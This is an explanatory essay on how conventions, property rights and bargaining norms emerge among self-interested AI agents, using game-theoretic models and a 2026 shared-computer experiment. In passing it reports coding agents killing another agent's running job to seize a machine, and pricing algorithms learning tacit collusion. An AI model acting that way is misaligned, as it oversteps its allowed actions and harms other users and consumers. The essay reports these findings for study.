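# How norms, property rights and voting rules arise among self-interested AI agents, and whom they favour

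## What it means for a norm, a right or a voting rule to emerge

Groups that share a resource have to settle who may use it, who owns which part, and how to decide when members disagree. People do this with norms, property rights and voting rules, many of which developed through repeated dealings, without anyone designing them, and then persisted. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. Similar arrangements can form among them when several agents work for different owners and compete for the same resource.

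In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had five coding agents share a computer that only one could use at a time. Each agent had its own program to write, a deadline of 25 minutes and 1,000 credits to bid with. Before each turn, the agents stated which place in the queue they wanted, for how long and at what price. They could then message one another privately, and each cast a ballot ranking the queue. The researchers told the agents to order the queue mainly by bid, but the agents added rules of their own. One proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because every agent could apply that rule without further discussion, and another later cited it as the established tie-break. Some pairs made standing agreements to yield to each other, and some coalitions gave slots to a favoured member over an outsider with a similar claim.

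Kumar and colleagues call such a rule an emergent institution if the agents devised it themselves and it lasts beyond the round in which they made it. Nobody who set up the machine chose these rules, so we can ask how they arose, what keeps them in place, and which agents get more machine time because of them.

### Conventions, norms, rights and votes

A convention is a regularity that each agent prefers to follow as long as enough others follow it. David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. On that account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out in full, everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and a different regularity would also have worked. Driving on the right is the standard example. The tie-break by task number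 also fits, since the agents could have used order of arrival instead. Lewis also required that each party want everyone else to conform. That is too strict for property, because an agent that defends what it holds would be better off if nobody else defended anything. The looser definition in the first sentence omits this requirement, so it covers property as well.

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour whose breach others disapprove of or punish. Not every common habit qualifies. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, points out that she brushes her teeth whatever other people do, but would not ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Beliefs of this sort are hard to inspect in a machine, so Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose three tests that look only at behaviour:

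1. Variation in the behaviour shrinks across the population.
2. The regularity depends on the agents' power to reward and punish one another, so that it disappears when an experimenter takes that power away (or else it depended on that power at some earlier time).
3. Repeated runs from similar starting points settle on different versions of the behaviour.

Animals that all drink at the only waterhole fail the second test. High-frequency trading firms fail the third. Each firm's speed reduces its rivals' profits, but in every market of that design, firms end up racing to be as fast as the technology allows.

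Bicchieri rejects purely behavioural accounts and gives a good counterexample. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik, a starving people who hunted alone and mended their roofs at night to avoid any duty to share or return a favour. A norm of reciprocity shaped their lives, although hardly anyone could be seen obeying it. The first test would also miss an AI agent that stays away from a shared pool to avoid its rules. Behavioural tests are still unusually practical for machines, because experimenters can rerun a population of agents hundreds of times and switch off its sanctions, which nobody can do with a village.

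A property right is a norm under which others leave a resource to the agent they recognise as its owner. David Hume argued in 1739 that such a right needs neither a court nor a contract. In his account, I leave you in possession of your goods because it is in my interest, provided you do the same for me, and neither of us has promised anything. The rule "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression" as people learn the disadvantages of breaking it. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) treats this passage as the origin of the modern theory.

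A voting rule is a procedure that turns the votes of several agents into one decision. Some animals have voting rules that nobody designed. Adult cows in a herd of African buffalo each turn to face a direction, and the herd leaves in the direction that most of them have faced, according to *Decision-making process during collective movement initiation in golden snub-nosed monkeys*. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* reports a similar pattern in wild olive baboons choosing between two departing subgroups. A baboon's chance of joining one subgroup rises along an S-shaped curve as that subgroup's numerical advantage grows. AI agents more often start with part of the voting procedure already provided. In SCARCE, the researchers supplied the ballot, and the agents worked out among themselves how to fill it in.

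### Two games

In game theory, such an arrangement can hold without a designer if it is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player gains by changing only its own. Suppose two of the coding agents, A and B, must each apply a tie-break. If they apply the same one, both get their work done; if not, their ballots clash and both lose the slot. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

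| | B: lowest task number | B: first to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **A: lowest task number** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: first to arrive** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game with two equilibria in which the agents match. The only difficulty is knowing which one the other agent will choose, and a shared expectation, from precedent or a single message, resolves that. Nobody has to punish an agent that deviates, because it loses the slot by deviating.

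Now let each agent choose between a short slot and a long one that eats into the other's time.

| | B: short slot | B: long slot |
|---|---|---|
| **A: short slot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A: long slot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a type of social dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by taking the long slot, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to take long slots and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome that gives them 2 each. Expecting restraint does not help, because A still does better by taking the long slot even when A is sure that B will show restraint. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Five service agents (for images, text, video, code and voice) share one server, and requests that make sense for each agent can together overload it.

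Repetition is one way to sustain cooperation. Let δ be the probability that the two agents meet again after each round, and let B play tit-for-tat, taking a short slot first and then copying A's last move. If A grabs a long slot once and then returns to short ones, it gains 1 in that round (3 instead of 2) and loses 2 in the next (0 instead of 2), if there is a next round. A therefore does at least as well by always taking short slots when 2δ ≥ 1, that is, when the chance of meeting again is at least one half. The same threshold applies if A would otherwise grab in every round. But mutual grabbing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. The agents must also remember each other. When Kumar and colleagues restricted one model, GLM-5.3, to memory of a single negotiation round, reciprocity fell from 18% of rounds to none, and coalition formation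 from 27% to none.

The other way out is a sanction, meaning a penalty that others impose for breaking a norm. Suppose agents that take short slots impose a penalty of 2 on anyone who grabs from them. Grabbing from a restrained partner now yields 1, which is less than the 2 that restraint would bring. Two grabbers do not penalise each other and still get 1 each. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both agents show restraint and one in which both grab. Bicchieri argues that social norms in general transform games in this way, and that the change lasts only while each party expects enough others to follow the norm. She does not think sanctions are always the reason, since people also keep norms when nobody is watching. The example above also assumes that punishing someone takes nothing from the punisher. It usually does, so when a norm depends on sanctions,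 it is not obvious why a self-interested agent would impose them.

### What self-interest means for an artificial agent

A self-interested agent acts to advance its own objective, whether or not this helps the others. The phrase covers three rather different things.

In a formal model, the modeller assumes self-interest by specifying payoffs and having players choose whatever raises their own. The players need not be clever. In the models Young surveys, they see only a sample of what others have done, usually pick the best reply to it, and occasionally make mistakes.

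A second kind of agent learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Such an agent is self-interested if its reward counts only its own results. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2020 experiment in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical parameters, the prices they settled on varied. No one had programmed the collusion, and it meets the tests for a norm.

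The third kind is the language-model agent, in which a large language model chooses the actions, usually with a memory and tools. Its objective is given in words, for instance as an instruction to maximise its own points, but the model also has tendencies from its training. Anagnou and Salge distinguish the stakes that an experimenter writes into the prompt from "emulated stakes", which the model has absorbed from human text and later fine-tuning. They cite a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. Five of the six models showed social conformity, which grows under conditions such as a named rather than secret ballot. In SCARCE, agents from the newer models sometimes gave up a place they had outbid others for because a rival was close to its deadline. So when language-model agents share, the arrangement may benefit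 each of them, or they may have learned to be accommodating, and observers often cannot tell which from the agents' behaviour alone.

Experiments that could separate these explanations need agents with real objectives of their own, and there are few. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, name four properties that a population of agents must have to count as a society:

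- **Individualised objectives:** each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even against the others or the system. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that build one product together do not qualify.
- **Rules and governance:** the platform sets shared constraints on what agents may do and see, and on what follows a violation.
- **Autonomy:** the agents themselves reason and decide. Trading programs that execute a fixed strategy form, at most, a society of the firms that run them.
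- **Scale and complexity:** many agents interact over a long time, and their collective behaviour does not reduce to that of the individuals.

Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system has all four properties. Of the eight systems they discuss individually, only three clearly give agents conflicting objectives. All three simulate competition in markets or marketing, and they are small, often with just two agents. One large simulation had 10,000 agents but gave them cooperative goals. SCARCE, which their review does not cover, does better on objectives, but with five agents it falls well short on scale. The second property can also interfere with the study of emergence. The more rules a platform sets, the fewer are left for the agents to work out, and Lee and colleagues warn that strict governance can block the behaviour researchers hope to observe.

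### Starting, lasting and gaining

How an arrangement starts is a separate question from why it lasts. Emergence is the start, and it often depends on accident, such as who proposed the first tie-break or which price the first few runs of bad luck ruled out. An arrangement is entrenched when it lasts because those able to change it gain from keeping it, or because no agent can profit by departing from it alone.

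The second of these mechanisms does not require anyone to intend harm. *Social Norms* (Young, 2007) gives an example in which landlords and tenants (or any principals and agents) must agree on one of three contracts. Contract A pays 5 to the landlord and 1 to the tenant, B pays 3 to each, and C pays 1 to the landlord and 5 to the tenant. If the two sides name different contracts, both get nothing. Each contract is an equilibrium once everyone expects it. A tenant in a society that uses contract A does badly, but one who holds out alone for C gets 0 instead of 1, so the tenant accepts A. In Young's model, small random deviations favour the even split over the very long run, but people can be stuck with a worse contract in the meantime. Norms can outlast the reasons for them by decades. After a change in United States law in the early 1960s, workers could retire at 62 with essentially the same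 expected benefits as at 65, yet retirements kept clustering at 65 until well into the 1990s.

An arrangement can also emerge without becoming entrenched. In SCARCE, reciprocal deals tended to break down late in a run, as agents turned to bidding wars.

Who gains depends largely on influence, an agent's capacity to change what the group does. Its five recurring sources are force, votes, network position, attention and wealth. AI agents already have a version of force. Kumar and colleagues mention agents that killed another agent's running job to free a machine. The influence an agent gets from votes depends on their number and weight. Network position gives influence to an agent that many others deal with or that carries messages between them, and attention gives it to an agent whose posts the others read and answer. Kumar and colleagues tested wealth directly by giving one of five agents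 500 extra credits. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent won the front slot in 45% of rounds while its budget was nearly full and in 11% once it had spent most of it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it won 84% of rounds at first and still won 53% when its budget was low. Because the same head start faded with one model but lasted with the other, there is reason to distrust general claims that early advantages either vanish or become permanent.

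A common measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when all agents have the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group has everything. It equals the average difference between two agents' holdings, taken over all ordered pairs (including each agent paired with itself), divided by twice the mean holding. Suppose three agents get 10, 20 and 60 minutes of machine time. The differences between them are 10, 40 and 50, and each occurs twice among the nine ordered pairs, so the average difference is 200/9, or about 22.2. The mean holding is 30, so the Gini coefficient is 22.2/60, or about 0.37. The maximum for n agents is (n − 1)/n, so these three would reach at most 2/3, when one agent took all 90 minutes. The coefficient does not depend on which agent holds which share. If the three agents rotated through the shares on successive days, it would be 0.37 on each day but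 0 for their totals over the three days.

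## Ownership as a convention in a contest over a resource

A tie-break only requires two agents to pick the same rule. Property is harder because any rule leaves one agent without something they both want. The standard model of how such a rule can last without courts comes from biology, where it began as an attempt to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death.

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, considered male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs. Most biologists thought such restraint existed because it protects the species. Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain it using only what each animal gains. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, scoring 60 for a win and −100 for a serious injury, with smaller adjustments for scratches and time. A strategy of all-out attack averaged −19.5 against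 its own kind, while one that fled at the first dangerous move averaged 19.5 against the same attackers. The stable strategy fought harmlessly and hit back only when attacked. But if a single dangerous move injured the opponent 90% of the time instead of 10%, all-out attack became stable, because striking first became an advantage.

### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, used a simpler version with two strategies. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove makes a display and retreats if its opponent attacks. Let V be the value of the resource and C the cost of losing a fight. Two hawks each win half the time, so each expects (V − C)/2. A hawk takes V from a dove, which leaves unhurt with 0. Two doves each get the resource half the time, which is worth V/2. With V = 2 and C = 4, the row player's payoffs are:

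| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

A hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1, so hawks spread when they are rare. Doves also spread when rare, because a dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn −1. If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −p + 2(1 − p) and a dove averages 1 − p. These are equal at p = 1/2 (in general, V/C), where both average 0.5. A population of only doves would average 1. The mixed population averages less because a quarter of its meetings are fights, and the loser of each fight loses 4.

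A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. In biology strategies spread by reproduction, but the same calculation works for agents that copy or learn whatever pays. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to strategy J against strategy I. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so the newcomer does worse against the established strategy.
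- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so the newcomer ties at first but does worse once it starts to meet its own kind.

This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium, which allows any tie. Playing hawk half the time qualifies under the second condition. A newcomer that plays hawk with probability r earns 0.5 against this strategy, the same as the strategy earns against itself. But against the newcomer, the half-and-half strategy earns 2(1/2 − r)² more than the newcomer does, which is positive unless r is one half.

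### Fight if owner, yield if intruder

Now suppose that one contestant got there first and both know it, but that this makes neither of them stronger or keener. A strategy can then depend on the role. Later writers gave the name bourgeois to the strategy of fighting as owner and yielding as intruder. If each agent is the owner in half its contests, the payoffs in a population that plays bourgeois are:

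| Strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverse (yield as owner, fight as intruder) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The bourgeois strategy is evolutionarily stable because it does better than any newcomer. A population of bourgeois players also earns twice as much as the mix of hawks and doves, since nobody fights. That mix is no longer stable once agents can see who was first. A bourgeois newcomer earns 0.5 against the mix, the same as the mix earns against itself, but it earns 1 against another bourgeois player.

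But every number in the table stays the same if we swap the words "owner" and "intruder". Agents who follow the reverse rule, where the intruder takes and the owner yields, also get 1 against each other, and a hawk or dove that enters gets 0.5. When both rules have followers, the more common rule gives the higher payoff, so an early accident can decide between them. The model therefore explains why agents settle on some visible cue, but not why that cue is first possession. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) point out in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that a rule where whoever faces the sun yields would work equally well.

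Some animals seem to follow the owner rule. Male swallowtail butterflies occupy hilltops and normally drive off a newcomer without a long contest. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which the biologist Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long and damaging fight, as one would expect if each took itself for the owner. In another experiment, a male hamadryas baboon did not challenge a rival for a female that the rival had met 15 minutes earlier. When the researcher reversed the two males' roles with a different female, the first arrival again kept her. A difference in strength could not easily explain both results.

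The rule protects only the current holder of the resource, whereas by property we usually mean a claim that lasts while the owner is away. When researchers removed a male baboon from his troop, other males took over his females, and he had to fight for them when he returned. An absent owner's claim needs third parties to uphold it, and a two-player game has none.

The average payoff of 1 also assumes that agents take turns as owner. An agent that owns the resource in a share s of its contests earns 2s on average. If s is below one quarter, it does worse under the convention than the 0.5 it would get among hawks and doves. An agent that never owns anything gets 0, but it would get −1 if it alone started fighting. The convention can therefore persist even when some agents would be better off without it.

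### Why possession is the usual cue

Respect for residents occurs in animals from sea urchins to mammals, but Kokko and colleagues know of only two species, a social spider and a fish called the goldeye, in which residents systematically retreat from intruders. The two rules are equally stable in the simple game, so something else must favour possession.

In *Property* (2005), the economist Robert Sugden asks whether Hume was right that rules of property could evolve among people who care only about their own interests. To coordinate, these people must first notice the same cue, and Sugden thinks they look for a prominent relation between each person and the disputed thing. His example in *Possession* (2005) is the oil and gas under the North Sea. The surrounding states could all harm one another, so they needed a division that each would accept. The Geneva Convention of 1958 provided a default,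 the line halfway between neighbouring coasts. Anyone can check which coast is closest, and closeness connects each piece of seabed with one state, though it is hardly a principle of justice. Possession connects a thing with one person in the same way. Hume had already argued that the imagination joins ownership to possession because the two relations resemble each other. A rule that more people notice gains followers sooner, and people benefit more from following a rule that has more followers.

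One objection is that butterflies also respect residents, presumably without Hume's associations of ideas. Learning agents that fence off a shared resource in a simulation may lack them too. A second objection is that several cues can be prominent at once. Hume tells of two Greek colonies whose messengers raced to claim a deserted city. The slower messenger threw his spear and hit the gate before his rival arrived, and Hume says philosophers still dispute which colony owned the city. Equal division is also prominent, at least when the resource can be split.

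Experiments with people fit Sugden's account but do not settle whether it is right. In the laboratory contests reported in *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020), possession led players to coordinate on the owner rule and never on its reverse, and they coordinated best when the possessor had earned the position. But the participants had lived with property all their lives and may have brought the convention into the laboratory, including the idea that one should earn what one owns.

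Other accounts deny that owner and intruder are interchangeable, because owners may value the resource more. Econlib (2013), summarising an article by the economist Herbert Gintis, describes the endowment effect, a tendency to value a thing more because it is one's own, as widespread among animals. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest of endurance in which the owner values the resource more. A rule that the intruder wins could still be stable once established, but only the rule that the owner wins could spread in a population that ignored the roles. To explain why owners care more, Eswaran and Neary (2011), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, suggest that natural selection produced the sense of ownership because it gave possessors a strategic advantage in confrontations. That may be right for humans, but an artificial agent would have such an attachment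 only if its design or training had produced one.

Kokko and colleagues' model produces a difference between owners and intruders without assuming that owners are stronger or keener. The value of a territory and what an animal stands to lose by fighting both depend on how the whole population behaves. When intruders fight more, more of them die, so those that wait find a vacant territory sooner, and waiting becomes more attractive. Owners have no similar reason to stop defending. The researchers started with populations where everyone fought and ran the model with 1,000 random settings for death rates, the danger of fights and how often intruders found territories. In 592 cases it ended with full or partial respect for owners, and in 398 everyone went on fighting. The reverse rule evolved in only 10 cases, which required owners to die far faster than intruders, on average 44 times as fast.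 That rule was often stable here too, but evolution seldom reached it from a realistic starting point. I find this the most convincing of the accounts for animals, although it depends on deaths and vacancies, which many groups of artificial agents do not have.

A simpler reason applies when more than two agents want the same thing. Only one of them possesses it, so the rule "the possessor keeps it" determines who gets it. Under the rule "a non-possessor takes it", all the others would still have to compete with one another.

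*Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2020) reports that models in which agents can choose whom they deal with tend instead towards norms against ownership. If ownership were purely conventional, it should therefore be rarer than it seems to be. Ownership is a convention when the stakes are low but seldom evolves under those conditions, and when the stakes are high it becomes common but is no longer conventional. On this view, ownership may start for other reasons and become a convention afterwards.

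### When the intruder is stronger

So far, neither side has been the better fighter. Suppose now that the intruder would win a fight with probability q and that the owner will resist. Yielding gives the intruder 0, and fighting gives it qV − (1 − q)C on average. It therefore gains by fighting when

qV > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q > C/(V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 4, the threshold is two thirds. An intruder with a 60% chance of winning expects 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 from a fight, so it leaves the owner alone. An intruder with a 75% chance expects 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so it attacks. An owner that resists this intruder expects 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. It does better to give up the resource, so property can change hands without a fight when the intruder's chance of winning is above the threshold.

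The convention does protect some weak owners. An owner with a 40% chance of winning, for example, keeps its resource. Below one chance in three, the convention no longer protects the owner, who keeps the resource only if the intruder is not interested in it. Maynard Smith and Parker found the same limit for any rule under which the stronger side yields. If the stronger side wins with probability x, the rule is stable only when x/(1 − x) is less than C/V, which here means x below two thirds.

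The threshold moves with the stakes:

| Value of the resource (V) | Cost of losing (C) | Intruder attacks if its chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 4 | 33% |

Property is safest when an attacker would gain little by taking it and lose a lot by failing. A valuable resource with a weak owner is the most exposed. An attacker that loses nothing by failing, such as a program that can try again, has a C near zero and will attack even when its chance of winning is very small.

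When the contestants differ in both strength and how much they want the resource, the side with the higher ratio of value to cost fights and the other retreats, according to *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. An owner rule can still take over if the two sides are fairly similar and owners tend to have the higher ratio, which they often do. In one version of Kokko and colleagues' model, half of all animals were born strong, and the stronger always won. At equilibrium, 94% of owners were strong, compared with 48% of those without a territory. Intruders challenged owners in about 23% of encounters, down from about 40% when strength did not vary. Intruders that appear to respect ownership may partly be avoiding opponents that are likely to be strong.

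This assumes that both sides know q. If each thinks it is the stronger, they fight. Cues can also mislead. Smaller funnel-web spiders retreat, but gluing a lead weight to a loser can make it a winner (*This Week's Citation Classic*, Current Contents, 1989). Maynard Smith and Parker showed that bluffing spreads if opponents cannot detect it, so an owner that only looks strong may gain as much as one that is.

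### Repeated contests and allies

The threshold comes from a single contest between two agents. Maynard Smith and Parker acknowledged that territory and rank in animals often depend on earlier meetings between the same individuals, but they left such meetings out.

Repetition can make property less safe. Suppose the winner collects 2 now and 2 in each later round, and another round follows with probability δ. The prize is then worth 2/(1 − δ), which is 4 when δ is 0.5 and 8 when δ is 0.75. If losing a fight still means a one-time loss of 4, the chance of winning above which fighting is worthwhile falls from 67% in a single round to 50% and then 33%. When the prize is 8, the owner has as much to gain from fighting as the challenger, so evenly matched agents both fight and the convention fails.

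Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, argues that respect for ownership itself pushes in this direction. Where others respect owners, a successful intruder keeps its prize for a long time, which raises V. An intruder that can reproduce only with a territory, and will rarely find an empty one, loses almost nothing by risking death, which lowers C. With V = 2 and C = 0.5, it attacks if its chance of winning is above 20%. Grafen calls this the desperado effect, in which agents that always lose under a convention have no reason to respect it. This undercuts the earlier result that an agent that never owns anything still does best to yield, because that result held C at 4. A rule favouring older animals avoids the problem, since the young who yield today can expect to win later. Short-lived resources also avoid it. Speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight,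 and a butterfly without a patch may find one within hours. A turn on a shared computer is similar if turns come round often, but permanent control of the machine would create desperados.

Repeated meetings can also protect owners if other agents punish an attacker later, for instance by refusing to deal with it. Suppose the punishment lowers the attacker's payoff by R, whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking is then worthwhile only if q > (C + R)/(V + C). With R = 1 the threshold rises to 83%, and with R = 2 even an intruder certain to win gains nothing. As with tit-for-tat, this works only if agents remember one another, and it also requires someone willing to punish.

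Allies on either side can change q. An intruder with an even chance of winning gains nothing by attacking alone. If two intruders attack together, split the prize and each risk a loss of 4, each needs q × 1 > (1 − q) × 4, so their joint chance of winning must be above 80%. A lone attacker needs only 67%, so a coalition forms only when an extra member improves the odds enough to make up for its share. A large coalition facing an isolated owner may easily meet that condition, which comes up again in the argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. Allies of the owner lower q. If their support cuts a strong intruder's chance from 75% to 50%, the intruder's expected payoff is −1, so it stays away and the allies never have to fight. But the intruder must believe that they would fight, even though each would risk losing 4 to defend another agent's property.

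## Bargaining agents that sort themselves into classes

The ownership convention gives one agent the whole resource. But many resources can be divided, and then two agents with equal claims have to agree on shares. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents who can learn to split equally. If the agents carry a visible mark, such as a colour, they can also end up in two classes, with members of one taking 70% whenever they meet members of the other.

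### How an agent picks its demand

Two agents meet, and each demands 30, 50 or 70 out of 100 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both agents get what they asked for and lose any remainder. Otherwise both get nothing. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
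| **Demand 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Demand 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in which each agent makes a definite demand: both agents demand 50, or either one demands 70 and the other 30. All three divide the full amount, so they differ only in how much each agent gets.

In each period, the simulation pairs agents at random. An agent remembers what a fixed number of its most recent partners demanded, and expects its next partner to behave like them. If shares l, m and h of the remembered partners demanded 30, 50 and 70, its expected payoffs are:

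- 30 for demanding 30
- 50(l + m) for demanding 50
- 70l for demanding 70

The agent usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, which is its best reply. With a small probability, the error rate, it picks one of the three at random. Here are three agents that each remember ten partners:

| Partners who demanded 30, 50 and 70 | 30 pays | 50 pays | 70 pays | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
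| 4, 3 and 3 | 30 | 35 | 28 | 50 |
| 3, 2 and 5 | 30 | 25 | 21 | 30 |
| 6, 1 and 3 | 30 | 35 | 42 | 70 |

Agents therefore give way after meeting aggressive partners and become aggressive after meeting timid ones. An agent that has never met a demand for half has no reason to make one. If a share l of its past partners demanded 30, demanding 50 yields 50l on average and demanding 70 yields 70l, which is more unless l is zero, and then demanding 30 is best.

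### A population without marks

If everyone remembers only demands of 50, an agent gets 50 by demanding 50, 30 by demanding 30 and nothing by demanding 70. Everyone therefore demands 50 again, which fills their memories with more demands of 50. A few errors do not disturb this, because at least four of an agent's ten memories must be demands of 70 before demanding 30 earns as much as demanding 50.

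Without marks, a 70/30 division cannot become a norm because two strangers have no way to know which of them should ask for 70. The population can instead fall into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, where some agents demand 70, others demand 30, and individuals switch between the two depending on the partners they happen to meet. Two agents who both demand 70 get nothing, and two who both demand 30 leave 40 unclaimed. Agents in this state averaged about a quarter of the resource, half of what they would get under the equal norm. One such state, in a population of 100, lasted more than a billion periods.

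Axtell and colleagues report that if errors are rare, memories are long and the population is large relative to memory length, the population will, in the long run, spend nearly all its time at or near the equal split. But it may take extremely long to get there. With ten agents and an error rate of 10%, the average wait to leave the fractious state was on the order of a thousand periods when agents remembered ten partners, over 100,000 when they remembered 13, and about a million when they remembered 18. The wait also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Longer memories slow change because a few unusual partners make up a smaller part of what each agent remembers. Lower error rates also slow it because they make unusual demands rarer.

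### Two marked groups

Now suppose that half the agents are dark and half are light. Colour has no effect on payoffs or abilities, but each agent remembers dark and light partners separately and responds to a partner based on its memories of that colour. Two agents can now use colour to decide who should yield, as agents used first possession in the contest over territory.

If, by chance, light agents have met only dark agents who demanded 70, they will demand 30, because that gets them 30 and any other demand gets them nothing. Dark agents then remember light agents demanding only 30, so their best reply is to demand 70. Each side's behaviour confirms what the other expects, even if no agent believes that dark agents deserve more.

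Axtell and colleagues ran this version with 50 agents of each colour, a memory of 20 partners and an error rate of 20%. Different random starting memories led to different societies. In one run, nearly everyone was splitting equally by period 150. In another, by period 225, agents split equally within their own colour, but dark agents took 70 when they met light ones. About half of all meetings are between colours, so dark agents average roughly 60 and light agents roughly 40, ignoring errors. In a third run, by period 260, dark agents shared equally among themselves and dominated the light agents, who were also stuck in a fractious state with one another.

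Equality is still the most stable arrangement in the very long run, both within and between groups, apparently because it takes more unusual partners to upset. A dark agent used to getting 70 does better to ask for 50 once three of its last ten light partners have demanded half, since demanding 70 then yields 49 on average and demanding 50 yields 50. Upsetting the equal split takes at least four unusual partners out of ten. But this small difference takes a very long time to have an effect. Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long the class systems last, because even with ten agents of each colour, a memory of ten and an error rate of 10%, they saw too few transitions to equality to study.

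A light agent that is alone in asking a dark partner for half gets nothing. If all light agents asked for half, dark agents would soon start offering it, but the agents in the model cannot organise this.

The result also depends on how agents learn. In *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017), agents favoured the demands that had earned them the most, giving more weight to recent earnings. Existing biases between groups then grew stronger and lasted, which Weisbuch distinguishes from classes emerging without any initial bias. These agents could also all settle on demanding 30, wasting 40% of the resource. A demand of 30 never fails, and an agent that stops demanding 50 does not find out that its partners would have accepted it. Best-reply agents cannot get stuck this way because they remember their partners' demands, and the best reply to partners who always demand 30 is to demand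 70. Many learning algorithms are closer to Weisbuch's agents because they learn from their own rewards.

### More information, better terms

So far, all agents have remembered the same number of bargains. The economist Peyton Young, who helped design the class model, showed in 1993 that the side that sees more past bargains tends to get better terms. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) restates Young's 1993 model, in which two populations bargain over finely divisible shares. Any division can become a convention, and errors determine which one is most common in the long run.

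Suppose side A customarily gets a share x and side B gets 1 − x. Each member of A looks at a past bargains, and each member of B looks at b. Occasionally, a member of B mistakenly demands slightly more than usual, by an amount d. If a fraction f of the bargains in an A member's sample contain this higher demand, insisting on x pays x(1 − f) on average, while conceding pays x − d for certain. Conceding is better when f > d/x, that is, after about ad/x mistakes. By the same reasoning, a member of B concedes after about bd/(1 − x) mistakes by A. The convention is hardest to upset when these two numbers are equal, so that neither side is the weak point:

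a/x = b/(1 − x), and therefore x = a/(a + b).

If members of A see 20 past bargains and members of B see 10, A gets two thirds. One unusual demand is 5% of A's evidence but 10% of B's, so B concedes sooner. The formula assumes that agents value every unit equally. A side that is more averse to risk gets less, because it prefers a smaller but certain share. When members of a group have different amounts of information, the least informed member determines the whole group's share.

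Agastya changed one rule so that two agents who together ask for less than the whole each also receive a fixed part of what is left over. The side that collects more of the leftovers does worse, because it loses less by conceding and so concedes more readily. If A collects half of any leftover and B collects none, equally informed sides end up with about one third for A and two thirds for B. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some agents anticipate the other side's best reply. This helped them in some cases, but if everyone was equally informed, the long-run division stayed the same.

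In his 2015 review, Young describes a test by the economist Edoardo Gallo. Six people bargained as buyers with a programmed seller over 17 units for 50 rounds, and each saw some of the seller's past demands to their neighbours in a network. When every buyer had four neighbours and saw eight demands, the buyers asked for about 10% more than in a star-shaped network, where five of the six saw only two. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but not of the predicted size. The seller sampled eight past demands, so the formula predicts that buyers in the star network would get under 4 units, whereas groups that settled on a norm got 9 to 14. Fifty rounds may be too few to test a long-run prediction, and the buyers may have learned to exploit a seller that mostly responded to past demands.

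Illinois farm contracts show how strongly a customary division can hold. Young reports that over 98% of the contracts in a survey of several thousand farms gave the landowner a half, two fifths or a third of the harvest. In one northern county the split was almost always half and half, although the best farms were nearly twice as productive as the worst. Tenants on good land gained from this uniformity because they kept part of the extra yield without being more productive themselves.

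### Why a small group can end up with less

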